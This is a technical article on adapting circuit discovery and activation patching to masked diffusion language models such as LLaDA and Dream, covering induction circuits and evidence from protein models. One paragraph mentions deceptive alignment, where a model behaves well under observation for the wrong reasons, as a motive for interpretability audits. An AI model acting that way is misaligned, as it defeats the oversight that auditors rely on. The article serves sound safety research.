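# Circuit discovery and activation patching in masked diffusion language models

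## How masked diffusion models generate text, and what circuit methods assume

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by filling in blanks. It starts with a sequence of placeholders called mask tokens. In each pass, it predicts a token (a word or a piece of a word) for every masked position at once and keeps some of those predictions. It repeats this until no masks remain. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning that they predict tokens one at a time, each from only the tokens to its left.

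Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It aims to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour of a model. The standard experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Researchers developed these methods on autoregressive models, and some of the assumptions they made there fail in a model that uses context on both sides.

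### Training on masked text

Take a sentence $x_0$ of $L$ tokens. The training procedure draws a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by the mask token. The network receives the damaged sentence $x_t$ and outputs, at each masked position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used this recipe to train the model LLaDA, with the loss

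$$\ell = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t).$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masked positions, so visible tokens add nothing to the loss, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gives the true token. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over sentences, values of $t$ and random choices of mask. Suppose the sentence is "The Louvre is in Paris", $t = 0.4$, and the masks fall on "Louvre" and "Paris". If the network gives those words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39. The sum is 2.08, and dividing by 0.4 gives a loss of 5.2.

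On average $tL$ tokens are masked at level $t$, so the factor $1/t$ keeps heavily masked sentences from counting more in the loss just because they contain more blanks. Each individual blank gets more weight when fewer tokens are masked, so Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, describe the factor as giving more importance to the steps closest to clean text. With this weighting, the average loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. BERT, an older masked model, was trained at one fixed masking rate. According to Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, randomising that rate is the main change that turns BERT into a model one can sample text from.

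This affects circuit work because the same weights must process inputs with one masked position and inputs that are entirely masked. A component that matters at one mask fraction (the share of positions still masked) may be inactive at another.

### Generating in several passes

Generation moves $t$ from 1 down to 0. Each denoising step is one forward pass, in which the model predicts all the masked tokens at once. To get from level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler then remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions and keeps the rest. In theory, it should choose the ones to remask at random. Nie and colleagues found it more effective to remask the predictions in which the model had least confidence, and Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion model now uses some rule based on confidence.

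The table follows a five-token answer to the question of where the Louvre is, with invented confidences. The levels run from 1 to 0.6 to 0.2 to 0, so the sampler keeps two tokens, then two, then one. (LLaDA spaces its levels evenly by default; the uneven ones here keep the numbers whole.)

| Pass | Input | Predictions at the blanks | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | The 0.90, museum 0.40, is 0.85, in 0.70, Paris 0.80 | The, is |
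| 2 | The □ is □ □ | Louvre 0.75, in 0.92, Paris 0.95 | in, Paris |
| 3 | The □ is in Paris | Louvre 0.97 | Louvre |

The unmasking order here is positions 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 2. The prediction at position 2 changed from "museum" to "Louvre" between passes because the input around it changed. The sampler fills tokens in the same pass without conditioning them on each other, which can produce mismatches such as "she sell", an example from Kuleshov and colleagues. Plain masked diffusion cannot repair these mismatches because its masking process never uncovers a hidden token, so training contains no examples of revising a visible one. Many deployed systems therefore add a remasking step that masks doubtful tokens again.

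### The models under study, and the models in use

Three open models recur in the experiments. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream has 7 billion parameters and began as Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model that Ye and colleagues then trained on 580 billion tokens with a masked diffusion objective. *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (Gong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes DiffuLLaMA, an earlier model converted from LLaMA-2-7B. Converted models are useful to interpretability researchers because they can be compared with the original autoregressive models. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) makes this comparison for Dream and DiffuLLaMA.

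*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has since scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, a stronger 8-billion-parameter successor with fully bidirectional attention. Kuleshov and colleagues list releases from companies, including Mercury 2 from Inception, Nemotron Diffusion from NVIDIA and Gemma Diffusion from Google. Nemotron Diffusion uses masking, but Gemma Diffusion uses random words from the vocabulary as noise, so every position always holds a word and the model can revise any of them. A method that depends on knowing which positions are blank would need reworking before it could be applied to Gemma Diffusion.

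Safety auditors have reason to care whether circuit methods still work on masked diffusion models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the interpretability gap as the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that behavioural safeguards such as red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation for the wrong reasons. Evidence from inside the model might help in such cases. But the survey does not settle whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to provide it, even on the models they were built for, so an auditor of a diffusion model is unsure both whether the methods are adequate and whether they transfer to the new architecture.

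### One forward pass

Both kinds of model use transformers, and the vocabulary for analyzing transformers comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits (one score per vocabulary token), which determine the token probabilities.

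Attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much attention passes between them:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

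The query at $i$ thus determines where the head takes information from, the value at $j$ determines what it takes, and $W_O$ writes the result into the residual stream at $i$. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

In an autoregressive model, a causal mask forces $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ lies to the right of $i$. The causal mask restricts attention and is unrelated to the mask token. LLaDA's transformer has no causal mask, but it is close to a standard transformer in most other respects.

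### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit in autoregressive models continues a repeated pattern. Given a sequence A B … A, it raises the probability that B comes next. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Say A stands at position 1, B at position 2, and A again at position 9:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and writes into B's residual stream the information that the token before it was A.
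2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 forms a query from its own token, A. The key at position 2 now contains "preceded by A", so the two match and the head attends to position 2.
3. The head copies the value it finds there, which raises the logit of B at position 9, the position that predicts token 10.

Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, as expected for a mechanism that needs two steps. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend back to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They suggested that such heads produce most of in-context learning, the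 improvement in a model's predictions as its context grows. Their evidence is causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

Every step of this circuit depends on the model reading left to right. B's position can hold information only about earlier tokens, and the query comes from a visible A. A model with context on both sides could equally match on the token to the right of a masked position.

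### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the model's internal activations. The corrupted run takes an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its stored value from the clean run. If this restores the prediction "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

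To put a number on the recovery, researchers usually take the logit difference, here LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), and normalise it:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The patch has restored half of the lost preference for "Paris", but it may have done so by lowering the "Rome" logit without raising the "Paris" logit, so it helps to check the two logits separately as well.

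The result of activation patching depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the word's embedding, a method common in work on factual recall. On GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than the swap did. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend the swap. In a masked diffusion model, researchers can also corrupt the prompt by replacing the key word with a mask token. Masked inputs are normal for the model because it was trained on them. But the extra mask removes the word and raises the mask fraction at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

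What activation patching tests also depends on its direction. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation in a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy case to show that the two tests can give opposite results. If a component C fires only when both A and B are correct, restoring just one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one doesn't break it.

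### Path patching and EAP-IG

A patched activation affects everything downstream of it, so ordinary patching cannot tell whether a head acts on the output directly or through some later head. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the nodes of the computation are the heads and MLPs, and the input to a node $v$ is the sum of the outputs $z_w$ of all the nodes that feed it. To patch only the edge from $u$ to $v$, the researcher replaces one term in that sum by its value $z'_u$ from the other run:

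$$\text{input}_v = z'_u + \sum_{w \neq u} z_w.$$

All other nodes that take input from $u$ still receive $z_u$. The edge's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, turned this into a procedure with a sender and a receiver. The researchers ran the original prompt with the sender's output taken from an altered prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original value, and recorded what the receiver would have computed. Freezing the heads in between removes every route that passes through another head. They then ran the original prompt again with only the receiver set to the recorded value.

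Testing edges one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small already has 32,491 of them, and the models discussed here are far larger. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate from calculus. With $L$ now a loss that rises as the behaviour degrades, and $s$ the clean input, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

the change in the sender's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge in the model at once. The weakness is that the slope comes from a single point. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean input, the edge scores near zero even when corrupting it would do great damage.

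Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, and the result is EAP-IG. It averages the slope over $m$ inputs blended from the corrupted embeddings $z'$ and the clean embeddings $z$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Suppose an activation is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the slopes of the loss at five evenly spaced blends of the two inputs, ending at the clean input, are −3, −5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0. EAP uses only the last slope, so it estimates an effect of 0. EAP-IG averages all five to get −2, multiplies by the change in activation (0 − 1), and estimates that corruption would raise the loss by 2. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends ($m = 5$) were enough in practice.

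A list of high-scoring edges is only a candidate circuit. They propose testing its faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside the circuit and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. If the full model scores $b$ on clean inputs and $b'$ on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores $c$ has normalised faithfulness $(c - b')/(b - b')$. They also found that two methods can recover circuits that both overlap heavily with a known one but differ in faithfulness, so overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

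### What the causal mask guaranteed

These formulas don't include the causal mask, but researchers usually rely on it to interpret the results. In a ten-token prompt to an autoregressive model, changing the token at position 4 leaves the activations at positions 1 to 3 unchanged in every layer, because the mask prevents those positions from attending to later ones. Researchers can skip these positions or use them to check the code, since any nonzero effect there is a bug.

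For the same reason, a prefix gets the same internal states whatever follows it. KV caching relies on this to store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new one. Interpretability researchers rely on it too. The state at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" is the same whether the prompt continues "is in" or "was designed by", so whatever a researcher finds in that state comes from those words and the ones before them. Researchers also know in advance the readout position, where they score the output. The next token comes from the last position, so every circuit has to end there, and information about the subject has to move rightwards to reach it.

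Without the causal mask, a head over $n$ positions has $n^2$ attention connections instead of $n(n+1)/2$. For ten positions, that is 100 instead of 55, and the gap grows with depth. If a route can stay at the same position between layers, there are 55 routes from the first of ten positions to the last through three attention layers with the causal mask, and 100 without it. Through 32 layers, there are about 270 million with the mask and $10^{31}$ without it. Nobody enumerates routes this way, and most of them carry almost nothing, but the counts show roughly how much the causal mask narrows the search before any experiment begins.

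The change at position 4 now reaches all ten positions after the first attention layer, because the softmax gives every position some weight. The difference may be tiny at most positions, but it is no longer exactly zero. Researchers can therefore no longer rule out a position by logic alone and have to judge how small an effect they can ignore.

A prompt's internal states depend on the answer that follows it, and even on how many blanks the user has reserved for that answer. Whenever the sampler fills a blank, every state in the next pass can change, including those at unchanged words, which is why LLaDA is incompatible with KV caching. Models that generate in blocks partly remove this dependence. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, block diffusion stores the keys and values of a finished block and reuses them for later blocks, so those stored states stay fixed while the next block changes.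 Positions within the same block still affect one another.

Researchers must also choose which denoising step to read the answer from. In the Louvre example, they could score the word at position 2 in any of the three passes. The input differs in each pass, and in the first the leading prediction was "museum", so "the circuit for this answer" is underspecified without a denoising step. Corrupting the input can also change the model's confidence and therefore the unmasking order, leaving the clean and corrupted runs with different blanks at the same step.

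### What survives within a single pass

Circuit methods can still treat one forward pass as a graph without loops, even when every position influences every other, because the layers impose an order. Position 3 can influence position 7 in one layer, and position 7 can influence position 3 in the next, but the second influence reaches a later state of position 3 than the one that influenced position 7. If the nodes of the graph are components at particular layers, every edge points from an earlier computation to a later one.

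Circuit methods require only that the computation within a forward pass has no cycles. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which used path patching to study numerical comparison, treats the forward pass as a directed acyclic graph. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) separates paths by giving each component that uses a result its own copy of everything upstream, a process that ends only if the graph has no cycles. Both constructions work for LLaDA as they do for GPT-2. LLaDA's graph appears to have loops only when it is drawn with positions but no layers, because its attention runs in both directions. The same drawing of GPT-2 shows no loops because information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. The situation is different between passes, since each pass affects the next through the tokens that the sampler has filled in.

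### Dream's shifted predictions

Even within one forward pass, two masked diffusion models can predict the same token from different positions. LLaDA predicts a masked token at the masked position, so the residual stream at position 5 yields token 5. An autoregressive model uses position 4 to predict token 5, and Ye and colleagues kept that arrangement in Dream to preserve what Qwen2.5 had already learned. They took this technique, called the shift operation, from DiffuLLaMA. Dream attends in both directions, but its hidden state at position $i$ still predicts token $i+1$.

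Dream predicts the token at a blank from the final-layer state one position to the left, and a researcher who forgets this will get wrong results that look clean. Nothing moves between positions after the last attention layer, so restoring the final-layer state at the blank itself has exactly zero effect on the prediction for that blank, even if much of the relevant computation took place there in earlier layers.

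The shift also affects which circuits a converted model can keep from its autoregressive parent. In the sequence A B … A □, Dream predicts the blank from the position of the second A, where its parent's induction head would have formed its query. LLaDA predicts it from the blank itself, whose embedding contains nothing about A, so some head must first copy information about A to that position. Dream may also retain more autoregressive behaviour in general, and its unmasking order is consistent with that. *MDPO* (2025) found that Dream was most confident about earlier blanks, much as an autoregressive model would be, whereas LLaDA was most confident about those at both ends of the masked stretch.

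Converted models do not all use the same convention. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts Qwen-style models and keeps the one-token shift, while *BYOD* (2026) converts models from four families and trains them to predict each token at its own position. Before patching, a researcher has to check the model's code or paper to find out which position produces which token.

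## Induction heads in small models trained to fill masks

A July 2026 circuit analysis shows how small masked diffusion models continue a repeated pattern at a blank, whose own embedding contains no information about the surrounding words. Heads in the first layer copy information about the blank's neighbours into it. Heads in a later layer use that information to find another position with the same neighbours and copy its token. That position may be before or after the blank, so the researchers call the mechanism a bidirectional induction circuit.

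### The models and the copying score

The researchers trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with matched architectures, using one, two or three layers of attention heads and no MLPs. For the analysis, they also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Without it, an attention score splits exactly into contributions from the embeddings and from individual earlier heads.

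To measure copying, they used random sequences of 256 tokens, repeated once. Random tokens follow no grammar, so a model can predict a hidden one only by finding it in the other copy. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct token over control sequences that do not repeat, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so a score of 4 multiplies it by about 55, for example from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 180. A high score therefore shows that a model copies, but the model may still get most tokens wrong.

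### Finding a token by its neighbours

Suppose the tokens W X A Y R stand at positions 1 to 5, and the same pattern returns at positions 11 to 15 with its middle token hidden: W X □ Y R. The blank is at position 13, and the token it needs is at position 3. An idealised version of the circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 13 attends to position 12 and writes into the blank's residual stream that X is on its left. The same head writes the same thing at position 3, because A also has X on its left.
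2. A next-token head in that layer attends one position to the right. It writes at both positions that Y is on the right.
3. In the second layer, an induction head at position 13 forms its query from "X on the left". The key at position 3 contains the same information, so the head attends there. Another induction head does this with "Y on the right".
4. Both induction heads copy A into position 13, which raises its logit there.

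An autoregressive model cannot have next-token heads, because the causal mask stops every head from attending to later tokens. The autoregressive circuit also differs in how it forms the query. Its induction head forms the query from a visible token, so only the key depends on an earlier head, which researchers call key composition.

Every masked position has the same mask embedding, so in the first layer the query at a masked position can depend on its position but not on the words around it. A one-layer model therefore cannot search for "a token with X on its left", where X is the word to the left of the mask. The bidirectional circuit needs earlier heads to supply the content of both the query (query composition) and the key (key composition).

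The algebra makes the match easier to see. Write $e$ for a token's embedding and $p_i$ for the embedding of position $i$. Let the matrices $P$ and $N$ stand for what the previous-token and next-token heads write, and assume that each attends only to its immediate neighbour. After the first layer, the residual streams at the blank and at the source are

$$r_{13} = e_{\text{mask}} + p_{13} + P e_X + N e_Y, \qquad r_3 = e_A + p_3 + P e_X + N e_Y.$$

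The attention score is $(W_Q r_{13}) \cdot (W_K r_3)$. Each vector is a sum of four parts, so the product has sixteen terms. The term $(W_Q P e_X)\cdot(W_K P e_X)$ compares the left neighbours, and a trained head can make it large whenever they agree. The corresponding term with $N$ and $Y$ compares the right neighbours. The mask's embedding adds the same vector to the query at every blank, so the head cannot use it to pick the source that matches a particular blank.

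### Evidence from ablation and from the weights

In the two-layer diffusion models, the score was 4.13 nats when the source came before the blank and 4.07 nats when it came after, a position from which an autoregressive model cannot copy. These scores mean that the probability of the correct token rose about 62-fold and 59-fold.

Removing either the previous-token head or the next-token head alone lowered the score by about 2 nats. These losses suggest that the matches on the two sides add up, with each side supplying roughly half of the score. If either head could replace the other, removing just one would have had little effect.

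Ablation shows that the circuit depends on these heads, but not what they do. The researchers therefore split the attention score from the blank to the source into its separate terms, as in the algebra above, for selected induction heads in six diffusion models. In some heads, the largest term came from the previous-token head at both positions, and in others it came from the next-token head at both. These matching terms ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Because the softmax is exponential, a term of 2.7 gives the source about 15 times the attention of an otherwise identical position without it. This is direct evidence for query composition, and because it comes from the trained weights, it does not depend on how prompts are corrupted.

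The evidence for the copying step is somewhat weaker. For one representative induction head, the researchers calculated how attending to a token changes the logits at the blank. In a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit. Across the full vocabulary, however, that logit rose the most for only about one token in five. Several heads can copy the same token, though, and their contributions add.

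### When two sources compete

The researchers also built conflict prompts, in which two sources suggest different tokens for the same blank. Suppose the blank stands in X □ Y, and the context contains X B Q in one place and Z C Y in another. Matching the left neighbour leads to B and matching the right neighbour leads to C, so the prompt can distinguish the two matches. In the idealised circuit, removing the previous-token head would leave only the route to C.

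A similar conflict arises in a much larger model. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, studied ESM2, a 650-million-parameter transformer that fills in masked amino acids in protein sequences. When they appended a copy of a sequence to the original, the model predicted each masked amino acid with near certainty, even if the sequence was random. Masking the corresponding position in the other copy brought the uncertainty back, while masking a different position there did not, so the model was evidently copying the amino acid from the corresponding position.

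They then replaced the amino acid at the corresponding position with two candidates, so that X □ Y corresponded to X B C Y. B follows X, as the blank does, and C precedes Y, as the blank does. ESM2 preferred C when the blank was near the left end of the sequence and B when it was near the right end. Away from the ends it showed no such preference. Kantroo and colleagues suggest that the model favours the candidate next to the longer unbroken stretch of matching context, since a blank near the left end has most of its context on the right. If so, matches from both sides compete in ESM2 as they would in the small models, but tokens well beyond the immediate neighbours also affect the outcome. The two-layer circuit, at least in its idealised form, has no step that measures how long a match is.

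Copying from either direction is different from recognising a sequence written backwards. In R Y A X W, the token A has Y on its left and X on its right, while the blank in W X □ Y R has X on its left and Y on its right, so neither neighbour matches. Consistent with this, Kantroo and colleagues found no copying from reversed repeats in either of two RiNALMo models, which are trained on RNA. The larger one did copy from reversed complements, in which the order is reversed and each base is replaced by its pairing partner. Reversed complements are common in real RNA because such stretches fold onto each other. Training can evidently teach a large model matching rules that go beyond "same neighbours on the same sides".

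### Where the advantage over autoregressive models comes from

The diffusion models might be better at induction because they have a stronger copying mechanism, or only because they have more context to match. One experiment tested this by hiding the right-hand context, which left the diffusion model with only what an autoregressive model would have. The diffusion model then scored 2.23 nats, well below the autoregressive model's 3.46. It scored 4.39 when both sides were visible.

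The advantage therefore comes from the right-hand context. With the same information, the diffusion model copies less well than its autoregressive counterpart, probably because the autoregressive model trains on left-hand context alone, while the diffusion model has to fill blanks in every arrangement of visible and hidden tokens. Hiding the right side lowered the diffusion model's score by 2.16 nats, close to the drop of about 2 nats from removing the next-token head. One intervention changes the input and the other changes the model, so their agreement strengthens the case that the right-hand match accounts for this part of the score.

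Putting the blank at the end of a prompt gives the diffusion and autoregressive models the same task, but it leaves the new half of the diffusion model's circuit unused. The diffusion model may then look like a weaker version of the autoregressive one.

### Copying over several denoising steps

During generation, a blank's neighbours are often blanks themselves. To test how this affects copying, the researchers varied how much of the sequence they masked. When they kept the two tokens on each side of the blank visible, the two-layer models still copied with 90% of the sequence masked, and the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats. When they masked the nearby tokens instead, the score fell to about 0.5 nats, which corresponds to raising the probability of the correct token by a factor of only 1.6. Three-layer models showed the same pattern. The circuit depends much more on which tokens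 are visible than on how many, although the same models also compute the overall mask fraction and use it in their predictions.

These tests used single forward passes, so what the circuit does during a full run is a matter of inference. If it needs a visible neighbour, copying can start only beside tokens that are already in place. Suppose the context contains K L M N O P Q, and the model has to restore the five tokens between a second K and a second Q, filling two blanks per pass:

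| Pass | Input | Neighbours that supply a match | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K □ □ □ □ □ Q | K on the left, Q on the right | L, P |
| 2 | K L □ □ □ P Q | L on the left, P on the right | M, O |
| 3 | K L M □ O P Q | M on the left and O on the right | N |

The unmasking order determines which side supplies the match. L comes from a left-hand match, P from a right-hand match, and N from both. If the second Q were missing, the same five tokens would take five passes from left to right, and the next-token heads would contribute nothing. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions should work inward from the edges without being programmed to, because only the blanks there have anything to match. *MDPO* reported that LLaDA tends to be most confident at both ends of a masked stretch. This fits the account, though ordinary grammar could produce the same pattern. A random order is riskier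 because a wrong early guess in the middle of the stretch gives the blanks around it a false neighbour to match.

The example also shows how patching could mislead. In pass 1, a researcher who looked for the copying circuit only at the first blank would find the previous-token heads and miss the next-token heads, and one who looked only at the last blank would do the reverse. Both halves of the circuit would show up together only for N, two passes later.

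A deeper model might be able to start copying inside a masked stretch, either through heads that attend several positions away or by passing a neighbour's identity along through extra layers. The masking test protected two tokens on each side, so it does not show that the immediate neighbours alone are enough.

### What the small models leave out

The simplifications that made the circuit easy to trace also limit how far the result extends. MLPs hold a large share of the parameters in an ordinary transformer and may do part of the matching there. Layer normalisation would make the terms of the attention score depend on one another, so the score might not split as cleanly in the original models. The analysis also covers only models with a mask token. Google's DiffusionGemma uses random words as noise, so its hidden positions do not share one embedding, and its heads must instead distinguish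 wrong words from right ones.

The tests are also limited by their use of random tokens, which isolate copying from everything else but exclude any copying that works by meaning. In autoregressive models, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text word for word, from concept induction heads, which carry over the meaning of a whole word made of several tokens. Removing the token heads damaged verbatim copying, while removing the concept heads damaged "fuzzy" copying tasks that depend on what words mean. A test on random sequences would miss concept heads, so the results from small diffusion models don't show whether masked diffusion models have such heads or whether those heads would also need neighbours on both sides.

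### The same heads in large protein models

The best evidence that the circuit can exist at scale comes from protein models rather than language models. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that completes repeats in ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM-C, with 600 million. Both are bidirectional transformers with MLPs, trained to fill in masked amino acids. The researchers used proteins in which a segment occurs twice and masked one amino acid in one of the copies. When the copies were otherwise identical, both models predicted the masked amino acid correctly at least 99% of the time.

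To find the responsible components, Pomerants and colleagues scored each attention head and MLP with a version of the integrated-gradients method behind EAP-IG. They made the corrupted input by replacing every amino acid in the unmasked copy with its most common evolutionary substitute, which removes the answer without changing the mask fraction. Recovering 85% of the performance took about 14% of the components on identical repeats and about 17% on repeats that differed by mutations.

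In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads appeared consistently in the circuit for mutated repeats. When these heads were clustered by behaviour, 99 fell into a group that attends to positions a fixed distance to the left or right, similar to previous-token and next-token heads. Another 43 favoured particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which attend from one copy of the repeat to the aligned position in the other.

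The connections between these groups resemble those in the small models. The amino acid embeddings had a strong direct effect on the fixed-distance heads (24.7 on the study's attribution scale) and very little direct effect on the induction heads (0.8). The induction heads had a strong effect on the output (40.9), and in the middle layers they were the first components to raise the probability of the correct amino acid. So the induction heads evidently work on information that earlier components have processed, as query composition requires. But because Pomerants and colleagues did not separate the query from the key, their result is compatible with the circuit in the small models but does not confirm its central step.

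Unlike an attention-only model, ESM-3 has MLPs, and much of the information passing between its attention heads goes through them. Some MLP neurons respond to groups of amino acids with similar chemistry, which helps the model align copies that have mutated. Others become active inside repeats and tend to suppress the prediction.

The protein models also use more than the immediate neighbours. For mutated repeats, Pomerants and colleagues masked positions next to a mutation, so at least one neighbour of the blank no longer matched its counterpart. Both models still correctly predicted about 79% of these positions. Kantroo and colleagues tested ESM2 on pairs of random sequences that agree only at every other position. Where the sequences agree, both immediate neighbours differ, so a circuit that compared only those neighbours would find no match. ESM2 still located the corresponding position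 and gave its amino acid a high probability. It must have matched on tokens at least two positions away, as heads with a range of fixed distances would allow.

### Copying in LLaDA and Dream

Large masked diffusion language models do copy. In *LongLLaDA* (2025), LLaDA always retrieved a fact hidden in a text of up to about 4,000 tokens. Beyond 8,000 tokens, LLaDA-8B-Base retrieved nothing with 1 or 4 denoising steps and some facts with 8 or 16. This effect of step count is compatible with copying that starts from revealed tokens, but it appears only outside the lengths LLaDA trained on, where the model's handling of position may fail for other reasons.

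No published study appears to have tested for the bidirectional circuit in LLaDA or Dream. The closest work on individual heads is *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They gave each head a retrieval score based on how often the tokens containing the needed fact were among those it attended to most while the model produced its answer. The heads with high scores sit mainly in the middle and deep layers, much as the induction heads do in ESM-3. But Dai and colleagues only measured attention and did not remove any of these heads. A head can attend to the right token without affecting the answer, and it can find that token through the meaning of the question without comparing neighbouring tokens.

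Other evidence on attention heads is even more limited. Kong and colleagues studied the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. In DiffuLLaMA, they found attention heads aligned with people's names, similar to those in its autoregressive parent. The influential components in Dream were less clearly tied to names. Heads aligned with names may copy a name from the prompt, but the study did not isolate induction heads.

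Behavioural tests suggest that the robustness of the small models does not carry over to harder tasks. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA and Dream multiple-choice questions whose rule the models had to work out from examples, such as picking the adjective out of three words. They left a single blank for the answer and added extra mask tokens after it. LLaDA's accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one, even though all the words before the blank stayed the same. Repeated dots in place of the masks lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points. Dream's accuracy fell less than LLaDA's, by 6 and 8 points at about 20 extra masks.

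This is compatible with the result at 90% masking because the tasks differ. A repeated random sequence contains the answer next to matching neighbours. In the multiple-choice task, the model has to combine evidence from ten relevant examples scattered among forty irrelevant ones. Piskorz and colleagues found that the harm to LLaDA generally grew as they added irrelevant examples. Extra masks may leave local copying intact while disrupting the use of a long context. Filling in the extra masks over 40 denoising steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and starting with the most confident predictions worked better than using a random order.

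Piskorz and colleagues also varied where the relevant examples appeared in the prompt. LLaDA and Dream did best when these were close to the blank, on either side, so both models can use examples that come later. But their use of context was not fully symmetric. Accuracy was lowest when the question came first, with all the examples to its right, and Dream generally did better with relevant examples on the left, perhaps because of its autoregressive training. The two values that were nearly equal in the small models, 4.13 and 4.07 nats, may therefore not be so close in large models that have to do more than copy.

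A direct test on LLaDA would need a new way to detect the heads, because the prefix-matching test from Olsson and colleagues starts from the current token, which at a blank is only the mask. A suitable score would measure attention from the blank to the aligned token in the other copy, once with only the left neighbours visible and once with only the right. Removing the neighbour heads should hurt LLaDA's performance on left-hand matches more than Dream's, because Dream's shifted predictions would still let it form its query the way Qwen2.5 did.

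## What changes inside a model between denoising steps

A masked diffusion model applies the same weights at every denoising step, but its input changes each time the sampler fills in a masked token. Its activations then change partly because of the new words and partly because less of the text is masked. Copying an activation from one step into another transfers both kinds of change, so the patch can affect the output for reasons unrelated to the words under study.

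### An internal estimate of progress

Neither LLaDA nor Dream receives the step number as an input. In theory they don't need it, because the correct probabilities for a masked position depend only on the visible tokens. Both models still carry a signal of how far generation has progressed, and so do much smaller models.

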